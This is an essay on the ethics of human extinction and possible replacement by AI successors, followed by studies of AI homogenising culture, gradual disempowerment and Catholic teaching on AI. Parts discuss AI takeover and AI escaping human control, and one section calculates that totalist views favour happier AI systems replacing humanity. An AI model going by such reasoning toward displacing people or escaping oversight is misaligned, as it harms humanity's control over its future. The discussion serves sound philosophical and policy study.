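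Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, answer that the neighbours do betray your trust but may be justified in doing so. Even without an agreement, you trusted them to respond to moral reasons, and your gift gave them a reason to set up the fund. But they may have badly needed a change in their lives, and giving it up may have been too much to ask. Kaczmarek and Beard also deny that our duty ends once a sacrifice becomes worthwhile, because there is no such point and a sacrifice can always become more worthwhile. Whether we must make it more worthwhile depends on how much difference we can make, how much we would have to give up, and how willing we are to bear such burdens anyway, and no one can oblige us to give up more than they gave up themselves.

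This deals with the demand for a cut-off, but it makes the duty hard to measure. The transplant case is persuasive partly because Jeff wastes the gift so quickly. If he had lived happily for forty years and then started drinking, few people would say he had wronged Michael. For sacrifices made centuries ago, extinction today would be more like this forty-year case, while for recent sacrifices it would be more like the original one.

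Finneron-Burns's other objection is that the argument assumes what it needs to prove. If the benefits lost through extinction are benefits to future people, the argument assumes that creating people benefits them, which its opponents need not accept. Kaczmarek and Beard reply that a good life can be good for a person even if it isn't better for them than never existing. Most of us accept the reverse, that creating a miserable life harms the person who lives it. We are also grateful to Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, Soviet officers who helped avert nuclear war, although many of us would never have been born if war had broken out.

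Kaczmarek and Beard argue that if we failed to create happy people, we would wrong past generations by making their sacrifice less worthwhile. The duty is therefore not owed to the people we would create. This answers the charge of circularity, unless the critic denies that a life can be good for a person without being better for them than the alternative.

### What humanity has begun

In 1978 the philosopher Jonathan Bennett rejected the idea that possible people's happiness gives us a reason to create them. He still thought it would be a shame if humanity's story stopped soon, because it has been "an exciting story" with unfinished long-term endeavours. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen, 2023) develops this remark into a theory that does not rely on duties to the dead. Knutzen is sceptical of arguments that do.

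Some activities have a goal that people can reach or at least approach. Science aims at a systematic understanding of nature, and each generation can get closer to it. Art is also worth continuing, but it has no such goal. Knutzen argues that completing or advancing worthwhile projects that have already begun is valuable, and that this value is separate from welfare. For example, many people would hope that someone finds a unified theory of physics even if it made nobody better off. Knutzen also imagines a choice between a long future with little cultural progress and a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full cultural potential. Average welfare is the same in both, so the long future contains more total welfare, but the shorter one seems more meaningful.

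One worry is that this resembles asking people to form a beautiful chain of lights that nobody will ever see. Knutzen has some sympathy with this worry but replies that science, unlike the lights, pursues something of real value and gives meaning to the lives of those who take part. That is a fair answer for science, but it is harder to judge how much welfare anyone should give up for such progress, and Knutzen doesn't try to.

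Samuel Scheffler's view is more about preserving things than finishing them. In *Why should we care if humans die out?*, Sinclair (2020) explains that Scheffler thinks the value of many of our activities depends on people coming after us. A medical researcher may be working towards a cure that will arrive only after her death. Teachers pass on knowledge, and festivals and religious rituals belong to a history that participants expect to continue. If we learned that humanity would end soon after our own deaths, much of this would lose its point. Dees notes that proving a theorem might keep some of its value, but even that would matter less with nobody left to use it.

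### Cohen and Oakeshott on keeping what exists

G. A. Cohen was a left-wing philosopher known for his work on Marx and equality. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. He distinguishes two reasons for it. We can value something as the particular valuable thing it is, or because of its special relation to us.

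*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates the first reason with Michelangelo's *David*. If Michelangelo could have destroyed it and used the same rare material to carve an even more beautiful Eve, on Cohen's view he should still have kept *David*, because replacing it would treat a masterpiece as a mere container for beauty. A bride who keeps her wedding dress has the second kind of reason, since a finer dress would not be the one she wore. Cohen applied both reasons to human beings. He thought we should preserve them because they have a certain form of value, and also because "they are us". He would not have removed all our bad traits, such as envy, because they are part of what we cherish.

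He did allow change. He thought All Souls, his Oxford college, could install electricity and still be the same institution, but that it should not become a different kind of place merely to produce more research.

Others explain the same judgements differently. Quigley's *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (2024) bases the bias on the pain of losing things we are attached to. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) notes that consequentialists can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as valuable in itself.

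In a passage quoted in *Michael Oakeshott on being a conservative*, the political philosopher Michael Oakeshott says that a conservative values the present because it is familiar, not because it is old or better than the alternatives. He expresses this attitude as "Stay with me because I am attached to you." He considered it a disposition rather than a doctrine. According to a passage in *Oakeshott on Being a Conservative*, it is strongest in people who have much to enjoy and could easily lose it, and weak or absent where the present offers little. A comfortable professional may feel it strongly, while someone who is poor or seriously ill may have good reason to welcome a transformation.

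### If happier AI systems replaced humanity

Suppose people gradually stop having children and AI systems take their place. Nobody dies early or objects, and people alive today lose nothing. The systems are conscious, and each has a welfare of 100, compared with 80 for each person who would otherwise have lived. A trillion individuals will live in either case.

A totalist should approve of the replacement, because total welfare is 20 trillion units higher. Discounting shrinks that gain but leaves it positive. A wide person-affecting view requires the replacement if AI systems count as people. A narrow person-affecting view permits it, since nobody is worse off. The main practical objection on all these views is that the systems might not be conscious. If an unconscious system's existence has no value, a totalist should want to be at least 80% sure that the systems are conscious.

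All the views in this section give us some reason to regret the change, but that reason often depends on what the AI systems do afterwards.

| View | What is lost | If the AI systems continue human culture and science |
|---|---|---|
| Burke and Dees | Human heirs who can take over each society | Much of the loss disappears |
| Kaczmarek and Beard | Human lives that earlier sacrifices made possible | The sacrifices may become more worthwhile |
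| Knutzen | Humanity's own completion of its projects | The projects advance, but humans no longer take part |
| Scheffler | The form of life to which people are attached | The loss is smaller |
| Cohen | Human beings, who are valuable and are us | The loss remains |
| Oakeshott | A familiar way of life | Some of it survives |

Kaczmarek and Beard's argument is weak here. They say that a sacrifice gives us moral reasons regardless of what the person who made it wanted. If a soldier died for his grandchildren and his death eventually made a trillion excellent AI lives possible, it did more good than he expected. To object to this outcome, they would have to give his intentions more weight than they do.

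Dees counts intellectual and cultural descendants as well as biological ones among those who might continue our projects, so AI systems that kept up a society's traditions might qualify as its heirs. Knutzen compares science to a relay race in which the whole team shares the victory, including runners who died long before the finish. It is unclear whether AI systems that ran the last lap would be on our team. Knutzen describes future progress as something humans will achieve, which suggests they would not be, but the theory doesn't explain why the runners must be human.

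The answer may depend on what "humanity" means. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason. The species would survive, but there would be no more complex language, art or science, and many people would say that humanity had ended. If humanity depends on these abilities rather than on the species, it could also continue without humans. She points out that Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that began on Earth. On that definition, the AI systems would count as humanity, and replacing us with them would not be extinction.

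Preserving human abilities may not be enough to preserve what people value. Johann Frick imagines generations of humans that each die out without a trace before the next is born. Every generation can reason and make art, but they have no sense of history, no traditions and no bond between parents and children. AI systems that knew our history and saw themselves as continuing it would therefore preserve more of what people value than equally able systems that started afresh.

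Cohen offers the clearest objection, because he tells us not to accept a better substitute. But in this example nobody destroys an existing person, and the people who would have lived later don't yet exist, so we can't cherish them as particular existing things. Pugh and colleagues raise the same difficulty about changes to future people's nature. Cohen's view applies only if humanity itself is an existing thing that outlasts its members, as a college outlasts its fellows. That is plausible, since many people think of a nation or a church in this way.

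Making the change slowly would not remove the objection. Cohen described a man who replaces his flesh bit by bit with perfect artificial parts, and called it "a ghastly scenario". Pugh and colleagues doubt that it is ghastly but agree that slowness alone does not make a change respectful. A glass tower in the middle of an ancient quad would be just as jarring if it took a century to build. Quigley's version of the argument depends instead on the pain of severed attachments. If each generation grew up expecting AI successors and was content with them, few people would feel this pain.

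### Whether every extinction would be bad

Knutzen accepts that the argument from unfinished business would not apply if humanity had never taken on such projects, or had completed them all. This limit could matter soon if AI speeds up science, because the sooner we understand nature, the sooner we lose that reason to continue, unless we find new projects. Knutzen replies that extinction can be bad for several reasons, and this one need not cover every case.

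The duty that Kaczmarek and Beard describe lasts longer, because people can always make a past sacrifice more worthwhile. But it holds only if the future is good. If a climate disaster or a cruel world government made every life wretched, continuing the species would not honour anyone's sacrifice. Frick likewise thinks that the value of humanity gives us a reason to ensure that it survives in a flourishing state, not that it "grimly soldiers on".

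Finneron-Burns imagines a disaster that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can survive and have children but never rebuild the population. If the survivors are happy, a totalist should consider this slightly better than extinction. She suspects most people would ask what the point was. For Scheffler and Knutzen, too, such a disaster would be almost as bad as extinction, since it would end nearly every tradition and project.

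These arguments also give us little reason to fill the galaxy. Frick observes that we can cherish something without wanting more of it. Finneron-Burns replies that humanity is more like a forest than a monument. People die, so preserving humanity means creating new people, though it is unclear how many. A population large enough to maintain human institutions might satisfy Scheffler, while a totalist would want the largest possible happy population.

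*Why Prevent Human Extinction?* argues against all views on which humanity's existence has value beyond the welfare of future lives, on the grounds that such views inevitably face conflicts. One obvious conflict arises if humanity could survive only by making many people miserable. Someone who values humanity's survival for its own sake must then say how much misery it would justify. Frick's focus on flourishing avoids the worst answers but doesn't settle cases in which some people flourish and others suffer.

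### Unjust traditions

An inheritance can include slavery as well as science. Dees gives the example of an ancestor who served in the Texas cavalry for the Confederacy, and argues that no one has a duty to continue a tradition that promotes evil. We can recognise a soldier's courage without honouring his cause. Dees also takes the example as a warning that our own projects may be just as mistaken, in which case our descendants should drop them.

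*There Is No Such Thing as a Political Conservative* presents conservatives with a dilemma. If they want to preserve every well-established institution, they must defend terrible ones. If they want to preserve only good ones, they need a standard of goodness, and that standard will mostly determine what they preserve. The paper concludes that conservatism can't be a complete political theory. It allows that we may still have some reason to keep institutions simply because they are ours, and the argument against replacing humanity needs only that kind of reason.

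Cohen avoids the first horn because his bias protects only valuable things, and he held that justice always overrides it. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, asks whether there should then be an opposite bias against bad things that exist. If so, we might replace a bad law with a slightly worse one just to get rid of the first. The new law would then exist and be subject to the same bias, so we could keep replacing laws until we had a terrible one. Cohen needs to explain why his bias applies only to good things.

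Kaczmarek and Beard's principle covers only people who chose to go beyond their duty. This excludes enslaved people and many conscripts, although they often lost more than volunteers did. It would be strange if we owed a duty to the officer who volunteered but none to the labourers forced to build his fort. We might owe the labourers something else, such as remembrance or repair. But Knutzen argues that injustice gives us reason to make amends if humanity continues, and no reason to ensure that it does.

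### How much better a replacement would have to be

Neither Cohen nor Oakeshott thought that we should keep everything at any price. Bader expresses Cohen's position as a formula. We should replace x with y only if

y − x > Δ(x)

Here x and y are the intrinsic values of the two things, and Δ(x) is the extra weight x gets for already existing.

In the example of the AI systems, humanity's future is worth 80 trillion units and the systems' future is worth 100 trillion. Suppose we add 30% to the value of whatever already exists. Humanity's future then counts for 104 trillion, so we should refuse the replacement. If each system's welfare were 110 instead of 100, their future would be worth 110 trillion, and we should accept it.

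Once the systems exist, however, they also get the extra 30% and count for 130 trillion. They could then correctly judge that the replacement was an improvement, even though we would have been right to refuse it. It would also then be wrong to bring humans back in their place. Bader thinks this inconsistency counts against treating existence as a source of extra value. He suggests that existing things may instead have a status we must respect, just as we must respect a person's rights even when violating them would do more good.

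Which version we choose matters a lot when the numbers are this large. If humans stayed on Earth, Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate gives them 10¹⁴ future lives. If AI systems settled the galaxy, they might have 10²⁴ lives, ten billion times as many. An extra 30% for humanity would not change which total is larger. Someone who accepts Cohen's formula and also adds up future lives as a totalist does should therefore let the AI systems replace us. To avoid that conclusion, they must either reject adding up lives, as person-affecting views do, or hold that we may not trade away humanity's existence.

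Oakeshott's preference for the familiar is not quantified, and it gives limited grounds for restricting other people. As *There Is No Such Thing as a Political Conservative* points out, a person may shop at a small local store out of attachment, but that does not show that the government should refuse a permit to a bigger one. Similarly, a preference for the present is a poor basis for stopping other people from building AI successors. It becomes a better one if most people share it, because a democratic government may take its citizens' attachments into account.

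### What these views would fund first

Alignment research still ranks first, because an AI takeover could end every tradition and project at once. But these views also give us a reason to care what aligned systems are used for. A perfectly obedient AI could help people phase out humanity, and a totalist might welcome that. Someone who agrees with Scheffler or Cohen would want a deliberate public decision before anyone set out to create successors.

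Cultural practices rise from last place to second. Even if English would serve the children slightly better, a minority language taught in school is valuable for Scheffler because it connects its speakers with earlier and later generations, and for Cohen because it is irreplaceable. Knutzen's theory supports archives and scientific institutions more than rituals, which have no goal to complete.

Slowing development comes third. It gives institutions time to adapt through the gradual reform Burke favoured, and people time to decide which practices they are willing to lose. Knutzen's theory counts against a long pause if AI would speed up science.

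Preventing lock-in ranks close behind. Burke thought that a state with no means of change could not preserve itself, so even a conservative has reason to oppose a regime that would fix its values forever. Such a regime could also stop scientific inquiry or erase minority cultures. Safeguards against misuse rank last on these grounds alone, since most attacks would leave enough people and institutions to carry on. However, an attack that wiped out a small community could still destroy its language.

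How much to spend on AI safety depends on what we can fairly ask of the living, and Kaczmarek and Beard set the limit at what earlier people gave up for us. Many of those people gave their lives, so spending 1% of national income, as Jones suggests, would be well within that limit.

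## How AI could interrupt cultural continuity

Cultural continuity is the passing on of languages, practices, institutions and standards from one generation to the next. An AI takeover could end it entirely, but AI could also interrupt it even if every system did exactly what its users asked.

Researchers describe three ways AI could interrupt cultural continuity. People who write and think with the same few models may produce increasingly similar work. Models trained on that work may repeat its ideas to users, which could entrench current beliefs. Institutions that rely less on people may also become less responsive to them.

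### Similar suggestions, similar writing

People who ask a language model for help with the same task tend to get similar suggestions. A good suggestion may improve each person's work, but if thousands of people accept it, their work becomes more alike.

The best-known evidence is a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser. Some participants wrote a short story unaided, while others had access to one or five story ideas from an AI model. Readers judged the stories written with access to AI ideas more creative, but those stories were also more similar to one another. A single idea raised a story's similarity to the others in its group by 0.56 standard deviations. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) remeasured the 293 stories with three other embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that a computer can compare,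 and still found increases of 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pools research of this kind and puts the average loss of diversity at 0.86 standard deviations, though from only six results in four studies. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) later repeated Doshi and Hauser's design with ideas from a varied set of AI characters and found no loss. Across 97 stories, similarity fell by half a point, which was not statistically significant, whereas the original experiment had found a rise of 0.9 on the same scale. This suggests that much of the sameness comes from everyone using the same assistant.

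People may also resist AI's pull toward uniformity when they have a reason to. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) had 200 people write short stories and 400 write pitches for a digital camera, half of them with an AI assistant. Some could earn a bonus for originality and others for technical quality. The assistant's full drafts were very similar, but most people edited them, which restored much of the lost variety. AI users who could earn a bonus for originality wrote more varied texts than those rewarded for quality, although the difference was significant only in the larger trial. Their texts were still less varied than those of people who wrote without AI. Participants with more experience of AI relied on it more and produced more uniform work, so familiarity may not solve the problem.

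AI can change a writer's conclusions as well as their style. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot. Those who let it write much of the essay were 69% more likely to take a neutral position than people without AI. These heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them. People who used the chatbot only lightly wrote essays much like those written without it. However, participants chose how much to use it, so people with weak opinions may have relied on it more.

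A second test avoids that problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and had three AI models revise them using the same expert feedback the students had received. The models changed the essays more than the students did, and mostly in the same direction, while the students' revisions went in many different directions. Even when told only to correct the grammar, the models often altered the writer's conclusion.

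### Drift towards Western style

If most people use models that learned mainly from Western text, their writing may converge on a Western style. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans. Each participant wrote in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and wrote an email asking a boss for leave. Just over half, chosen at random, saw autocomplete suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

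| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy of a program that guesses the writer's country, all tasks | 91% | 84% |
| Accuracy of the same kind of program, emails only | 83% | 60% |

Someone who always guessed "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the AI-assisted emails, so the program could barely tell the two groups apart. The emails mention no festivals or dishes, so the AI's suggestions seem to have changed how people wrote as well as what they wrote about.

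Similarity increased by 0.44 standard deviations. AI moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing by 0.22, and American writing towards unaided Indian writing by 0.12. The first festival the AI suggested was always Christmas, and the first food was pizza or sushi. Indians who described Diwali without AI mentioned details such as worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those who used it wrote more generally about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

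The finding that AI made the two groups more alike is fairly convincing, because several different measures support it. The evidence that Indians moved further is weaker. Agarwal and colleagues' statistical tests treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent, although the same 118 people wrote them all, so the tests overstate how certain the results are.

AI drafts can also pull writers towards either a direct or an indirect style. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Japanese and 89 American workers to write three emails to a boss in their own language. They wrote the first alone, then could use a direct AI draft for one of the others and an indirect, apologetic draft for the other. On their own, Japanese participants apologised more and made more polite requests than Americans.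 Each draft moved people towards its own style. The Japanese shifted most with the direct draft and the Americans with the indirect one.

Part of that pattern is expected, since people who already write like the draft have little room to move towards it. Sakai and colleagues also chose the drafts with the greatest contrast in style, so the experiment doesn't show how far ordinary tools shift people's writing. But it does show that the direction of the shift depends on the tool's default style, which developers can change. The models in the experiment already wrote more indirectly in response to Japanese prompts than to English ones.

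### Beyond the laboratory

All of these effects come from laboratory studies of short tasks. Evidence about larger populations is weaker and more mixed, and some of it did not hold up when re-examined.

An earlier study by Liu reported that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Liu and Shu reanalysed the same six million comments and found that the similarity measure mostly tracked length, because longer comments scored as more similar regardless of content. Conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking. Their measured similarity therefore fell and then levelled off, which looked like a break in the trend. Replacing every comment with a random one of equal length reproduced 81% of the apparent effect, and the effect disappeared once Liu and Shu controlled for length. The same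 problem produced an apparent convergence on technical question-and-answer sites, where answers had grown longer.

Other studies find that AI standardises expression more than ideas. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, found that code submitted to data-science contests from 2019 to mid-2026 became more uniform on the surface, but the contestants' approaches to the problems did not. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that Sourati and colleagues studied 880,000 texts and also found that style became simpler and more uniform while the core content stayed the same. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) finds that AI rewriting also weakens the traces that researchers' native languages leave in their English abstracts. It treats this result as an upper bound because one model rewrote every abstract in full.

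In poetry, ritual and polite speech, the form is much of what people pass on, so uniform style is a greater loss there than it would be if only the ideas mattered. None of these studies measures whether fewer children learn a language or a craft, so they do not show that AI has interrupted the continuity of any whole culture.

### Models that learn from their users

The second mechanism is a feedback loop. Suppose many people tell a chatbot that a certain remedy works. Developers train the next version on those conversations, and it repeats the claim to users. Users become more confident because they take this as independent confirmation, although it partly reflects what they said earlier. Developers then train the following version on conversations with these more confident users.

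Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, predict that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to change. In their mathematical model, one AI exchanges beliefs with N − 1 people, who also gather evidence of their own. The group never settles on the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other's belief, and a weight of 1 means taking its stated confidence at face value. With 100 users, the group goes wrong once both weights exceed 0.1.

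The condition is harder to meet than this suggests, because each person usually has less influence in a larger group. If the AI averages its users' beliefs, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1. People would then have to give the AI's stated confidence more than full weight. The model also leaves out fact-checking and conversations between users, either of which could break the loop.

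Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small GPT model repeatedly consulted an AI "authority" that summarised the group's own opinions. On each of four political and social topics, opinions clustered near one extreme. This shows how the loop could work, but the simulated people received no new evidence and were told to update their views after each consultation.

Qiu and colleagues' real-world data cover about 838,000 ChatGPT conversations with 167,000 users over a year. Ideas about morality, politics and religion became less varied over time among users of GPT-4, but more varied among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure of diversity, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The researchers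 call this early evidence and are not certain why the drops occurred. An update might also change what people use a chatbot for, which could explain some of the drop.

The range of ideas that AI systems produce does seem to narrow when they interact without people. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) finds that when models converse only with one another, their vocabulary can expand while the range of meanings shrinks. Including people can counteract this. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), stories from AI-only networks became less varied over successive rounds, while stories from mixed networks of people and AI started with less variety and ended with the most.

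Small languages are probably more exposed to such a loop than large ones. Suppose a language has ten million words of text online, all written by people, and AI tools add another ten million. Half the text in that language available to train the next model would then be machine-written. The same amount of AI text in English would make almost no difference.

### Institutions that need people less

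*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system rebelling. Institutions now serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people as taxpayers, officials, soldiers, employees and customers. If AI does the work, institutions no longer need people, and voting becomes a weaker check on a government that could ignore its citizens with few consequences. The paper compares such a government to states that live off oil revenue and therefore have less need to answer to taxpayers.

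Culture has also depended on people, because a custom survives only if people adopt it. Customs that ruin a community tend to disappear with it. If AI systems create, select and spread stories and ideologies, harmful ones could last much longer. Even in a good outcome, human culture might become marginal. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose artists use modern technology to make and share more elaborate traditional work, while their cultures have little influence in the states around them.

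People could stop passing on the skills of an occupation before AI can do the work well. Once people expect machines to take over an occupation, they have less reason to train for it, and employers have less reason to teach it. The damage may be hard to see at first. If careers last 40 years and practitioners' ages are evenly spread, a craft that stops recruiting today will still have a quarter of its practitioners in 30 years, but all of them will be within ten years of retirement.

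Fixing a problem in one area can create one in another. If a government taxed AI profits and made payments to people, it would protect their incomes but make them more dependent on the state. Having the state protect culture from AI would give the government more power over what citizens may say.

The argument is plausible, but it is a forecast rather than a measured trend. The comparison with oil states also has exceptions. Norway stayed democratic after finding oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state depends less on its taxpayers. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, police and soldiers, so it is limited evidence that institutions would survive in a state that no longer needed them.

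### Protecting languages and skills

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They propose measuring AI's share of decisions and cultural output, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI revenue to support human work. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, since companies and countries that evade them would gain an advantage. Measures that protect teaching and learning directly are less ambitious, but a community can often begin them alone.

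One response is to build data and models for small languages. Communities could pay speakers to record stories and ordinary conversation, have them judge a model's output, and keep machine-written text out of the training data. A model that is fluent in the language may still reflect someone else's culture. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (2026) cites *Fluent but Foreign*, whose subtitle reports that even regional models lack cultural alignment. A language survives only if people use it with one another, so a better test of success is how many children speak it at home or with friends.

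Communities could also control their own archives. They might license recordings for use in their schools but not in commercial products, or keep a ritual private. This gives people who distrust technology companies a reason to contribute, though someone has to decide who speaks for the community.

Limits on AI in child-rearing and schooling would protect the main route by which culture passes between generations. A school might let pupils ask AI for criticism only after they have written a draft, and forbid it to rewrite their work. Abdulhai and colleagues' results give this some support, since light users kept their own voice while AI editing changed writers' meaning. But the participants were adults and university students, so the effects on young children could differ.

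Finally, governments or guilds could pay to keep people in jobs through which others learn. When AI takes over routine work in a workshop, hospital or translation office, it may also take over the tasks beginners practise on. A subsidy would do most good if recipients had to take apprentices, because paying only existing experts would not train anyone to replace them.

A totalist values the welfare from a language programme far less than a reduction in existential risk, and so would mainly fund measures that also make a permanent loss less likely.

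| Measure | Would a totalist also fund it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models and data for small languages | Partly | They help people who lack services in a language they understand, and add independent data, but do little for the welfare of fluent bilinguals |
| Community control of archives | Rarely | Open data usually benefits more people, unless communities would otherwise share nothing |
| Limits on AI in child-rearing and schooling | Only with evidence of benefit | They are worthwhile if children fare better or become better at judging AI's advice |
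| Jobs through which people learn skills | Partly | Society needs people who can oversee AI or run essential services without it, but few crafts qualify |
| Several independent AI models | Yes | Variety reduces the chance that everyone shares one error or one set of values |

The last measure has some experimental support. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) tested groups of small models that repeatedly trained on their own output and found that the best level of diversity rose with the number of training rounds.

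For someone who values cultural continuity, these mechanisms make one change to the last section's ranking. Preventing lock-in moves ahead of slowing development, because gradual disempowerment would be a form of lock-in that nobody chose, and a delay of a year or two is short compared with a generation. Alignment research stays first, and safeguards against misuse stay last. Protecting cultural practices is a close second, since all three mechanisms could operate even if AI systems were well aligned.

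### When protection becomes lock-in

Using AI to protect a tradition can also stop it from changing. Suppose a community records its last fluent speakers and builds an AI tutor that corrects pupils whenever they depart from the recordings. Languages normally change as children invent slang and borrow words, but this one would stay as it was when it was recorded. Whoever controlled the archive could also declare one version of a ritual correct and silence members who had always disputed it. A totalist who worries about rulers using AI to make their values permanent could reasonably object to funding preservation projects that could do the same on a smaller scale.

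Defenders can reply that living traditions revise themselves. Cohen's bias towards existing things allowed his college to install electricity, and Dees asks only that people consider what they would lose before they abandon a sound tradition. On this view, public funders should support the people and places that pass on a tradition, and let those people decide its content. A programme could pay teachers without setting their syllabus, keep rival versions in the archive, and train the tutor on the speech of young speakers as well as old ones.

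Whether protecting a custom causes lock-in also depends on the scale of the protection. A custom protected in one community does not lock in society as a whole if members can leave and their neighbours live differently. A thousand communities that change slowly may keep more options open than a single fast-changing culture in which everyone consults the same models.

This reply doesn't cover traditions that forbid their members to question them or leave. Children are the hardest case, because they don't choose their upbringing. Support for a community's schools should therefore depend on pupils also learning what they would need to live outside the community, even if some then leave and the tradition shrinks.

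It can also be hard to tell whether a tradition is revising itself or AI is replacing it. If Japanese offices adopt blunter emails, workers may have come to prefer them, or they may just be accepting AI's drafts. Sakai and colleagues recorded how people write without help. Repeating that task every few years would show whether people's own style had changed, but researchers would also have to ask them whether they had wanted the change.

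## What religious and conservative thinkers ask for

Churches and conservative writers who share some of Burke's and Cohen's concerns have begun to publish advice about AI. Many of their requests, such as keeping humans in control and ending the race to build more powerful systems, would also appeal to someone who reasons from astronomical stakes. But these churches and writers usually start from a belief about what a human being is, and that belief also leads many of them to oppose futures that some longtermists hope for.

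### Catholic teaching

The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) concerns "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Encyclicals are among the most authoritative papal documents. Leo XIV signed this one on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII responded to the industrial revolution by defending workers' rights to earn a living wage and form associations.

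Pope Leo XIV has said that he took the name of Leo XIII, who wrote about workers during the first industrial revolution, because the Church now faces another one and AI poses new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. Catholic social teaching treats work as a way to contribute to society as well as to support a family, so government payments would replace only part of what people lose when they lose their jobs. If only welfare matters, large enough payments could make up for the whole loss.

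*Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note from two Vatican departments, had already set out a Vatican position. The encyclical gives the subject greater authority and places it in the same line of social teaching as wages and factory conditions. The International Theological Commission, a body of theologians that advises the Vatican, explained much of the underlying view of humanity in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (March 2026).

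The Commission's moral premise is that every person has infinite, God-given dignity, which nobody has to earn and no political or economic measure may diminish. This blocks the astronomical-stakes argument, because if each person has infinite value, a sum of future lives can't outweigh a wrong done to someone now. Taken literally, though, the premise would also give us no reason to rescue ten people rather than one. It works better as a limit on how we may treat people than as a measure of how much good an act does.

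The Commission also looks at history from the perspective of its victims. It warns that faith in unstoppable progress risks "trampling over the corpses of the defeated", and holds that history can't be fulfilled without justice for them. A strict totalist does not require this, and would accept almost any sacrifice for a large enough gain to future generations.

### What the Vatican fears most

The Vatican takes the risk of human extinction seriously but does not put it first. Its 2025 note says that machines that can kill precisely on their own are a small step from machines capable of mass destruction, so researchers' warnings of an "existential risk" deserve serious attention. But the note calls misuse by malicious people "more immediate and pressing". It argues that AI's future abilities are unpredictable, while past atrocities already show how people can abuse power.

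The historical record is a good reason to expect misuse, but a weaker one for ranking it above an AI takeover. Arguments from history will always favour familiar dangers, because something that has never happened has no historical record.

The note's firmest request is a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without direct human intervention. It quotes Pope Francis: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." One argument for the ban is that such weapons make war easier to start and could set off an arms race. Another is that machines lack the human capacity for moral judgement. If an autonomous drone killed one civilian for every ten that human pilots killed, someone who cared only about the number of deaths might want to use it, but the objection about moral judgement would still apply.

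The Vatican also wants regulators to oversee surveillance, and it opposes using AI to score people on their past behaviour. Suppose a lender refuses a 40-year-old a loan because an AI model counts a conviction at 19 against them. The Vatican would object even if the prediction were accurate for most people with that record, because the system leaves no room for mercy or for the hope that people can change.

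The International Theological Commission is closer to AI safety researchers in its views on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human ability in all areas. It criticises the race to build AGI for lacking caution and warns that the results could escape human control, especially if people let their own abilities weaken. Some people would then ask AI to manage the problems AI had created, which the Commission calls a "vicious circle". Bostrom's case for a short pause relies on a similar use of AI, since he expects developers to use a new system's abilities to speed up work on its safety.

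The Commission's technical forecast is poor. It calls AGI a distant goal and expects it to depend on future quantum processors, but the leading models of 2026 run on conventional chips and already do many kinds of skilled work. The Commission's warning about dependence on AI doesn't rely on that forecast, because people can lose the ability to check a system's work long before the system can do everything they can.

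### Transhumanism and the generations to come

Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. The Commission considers their search for immortality on Earth "both naive and arrogant". It objects to replacing or suppressing humanity, but not to medicine or to people's wish to go beyond what they now are. It thinks people find their real fulfilment in God.

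Belief in eternal life weakens Bostrom's comparison between launching superintelligence and having a dangerous operation. A Christian who holds this belief doesn't have to choose between extra centuries on Earth and nothing, so has less reason to take a large risk for those centuries. And if every life is a gift from God, nobody is entitled to risk everyone else's, even if belief in eternal life might seem to make extinction less serious.

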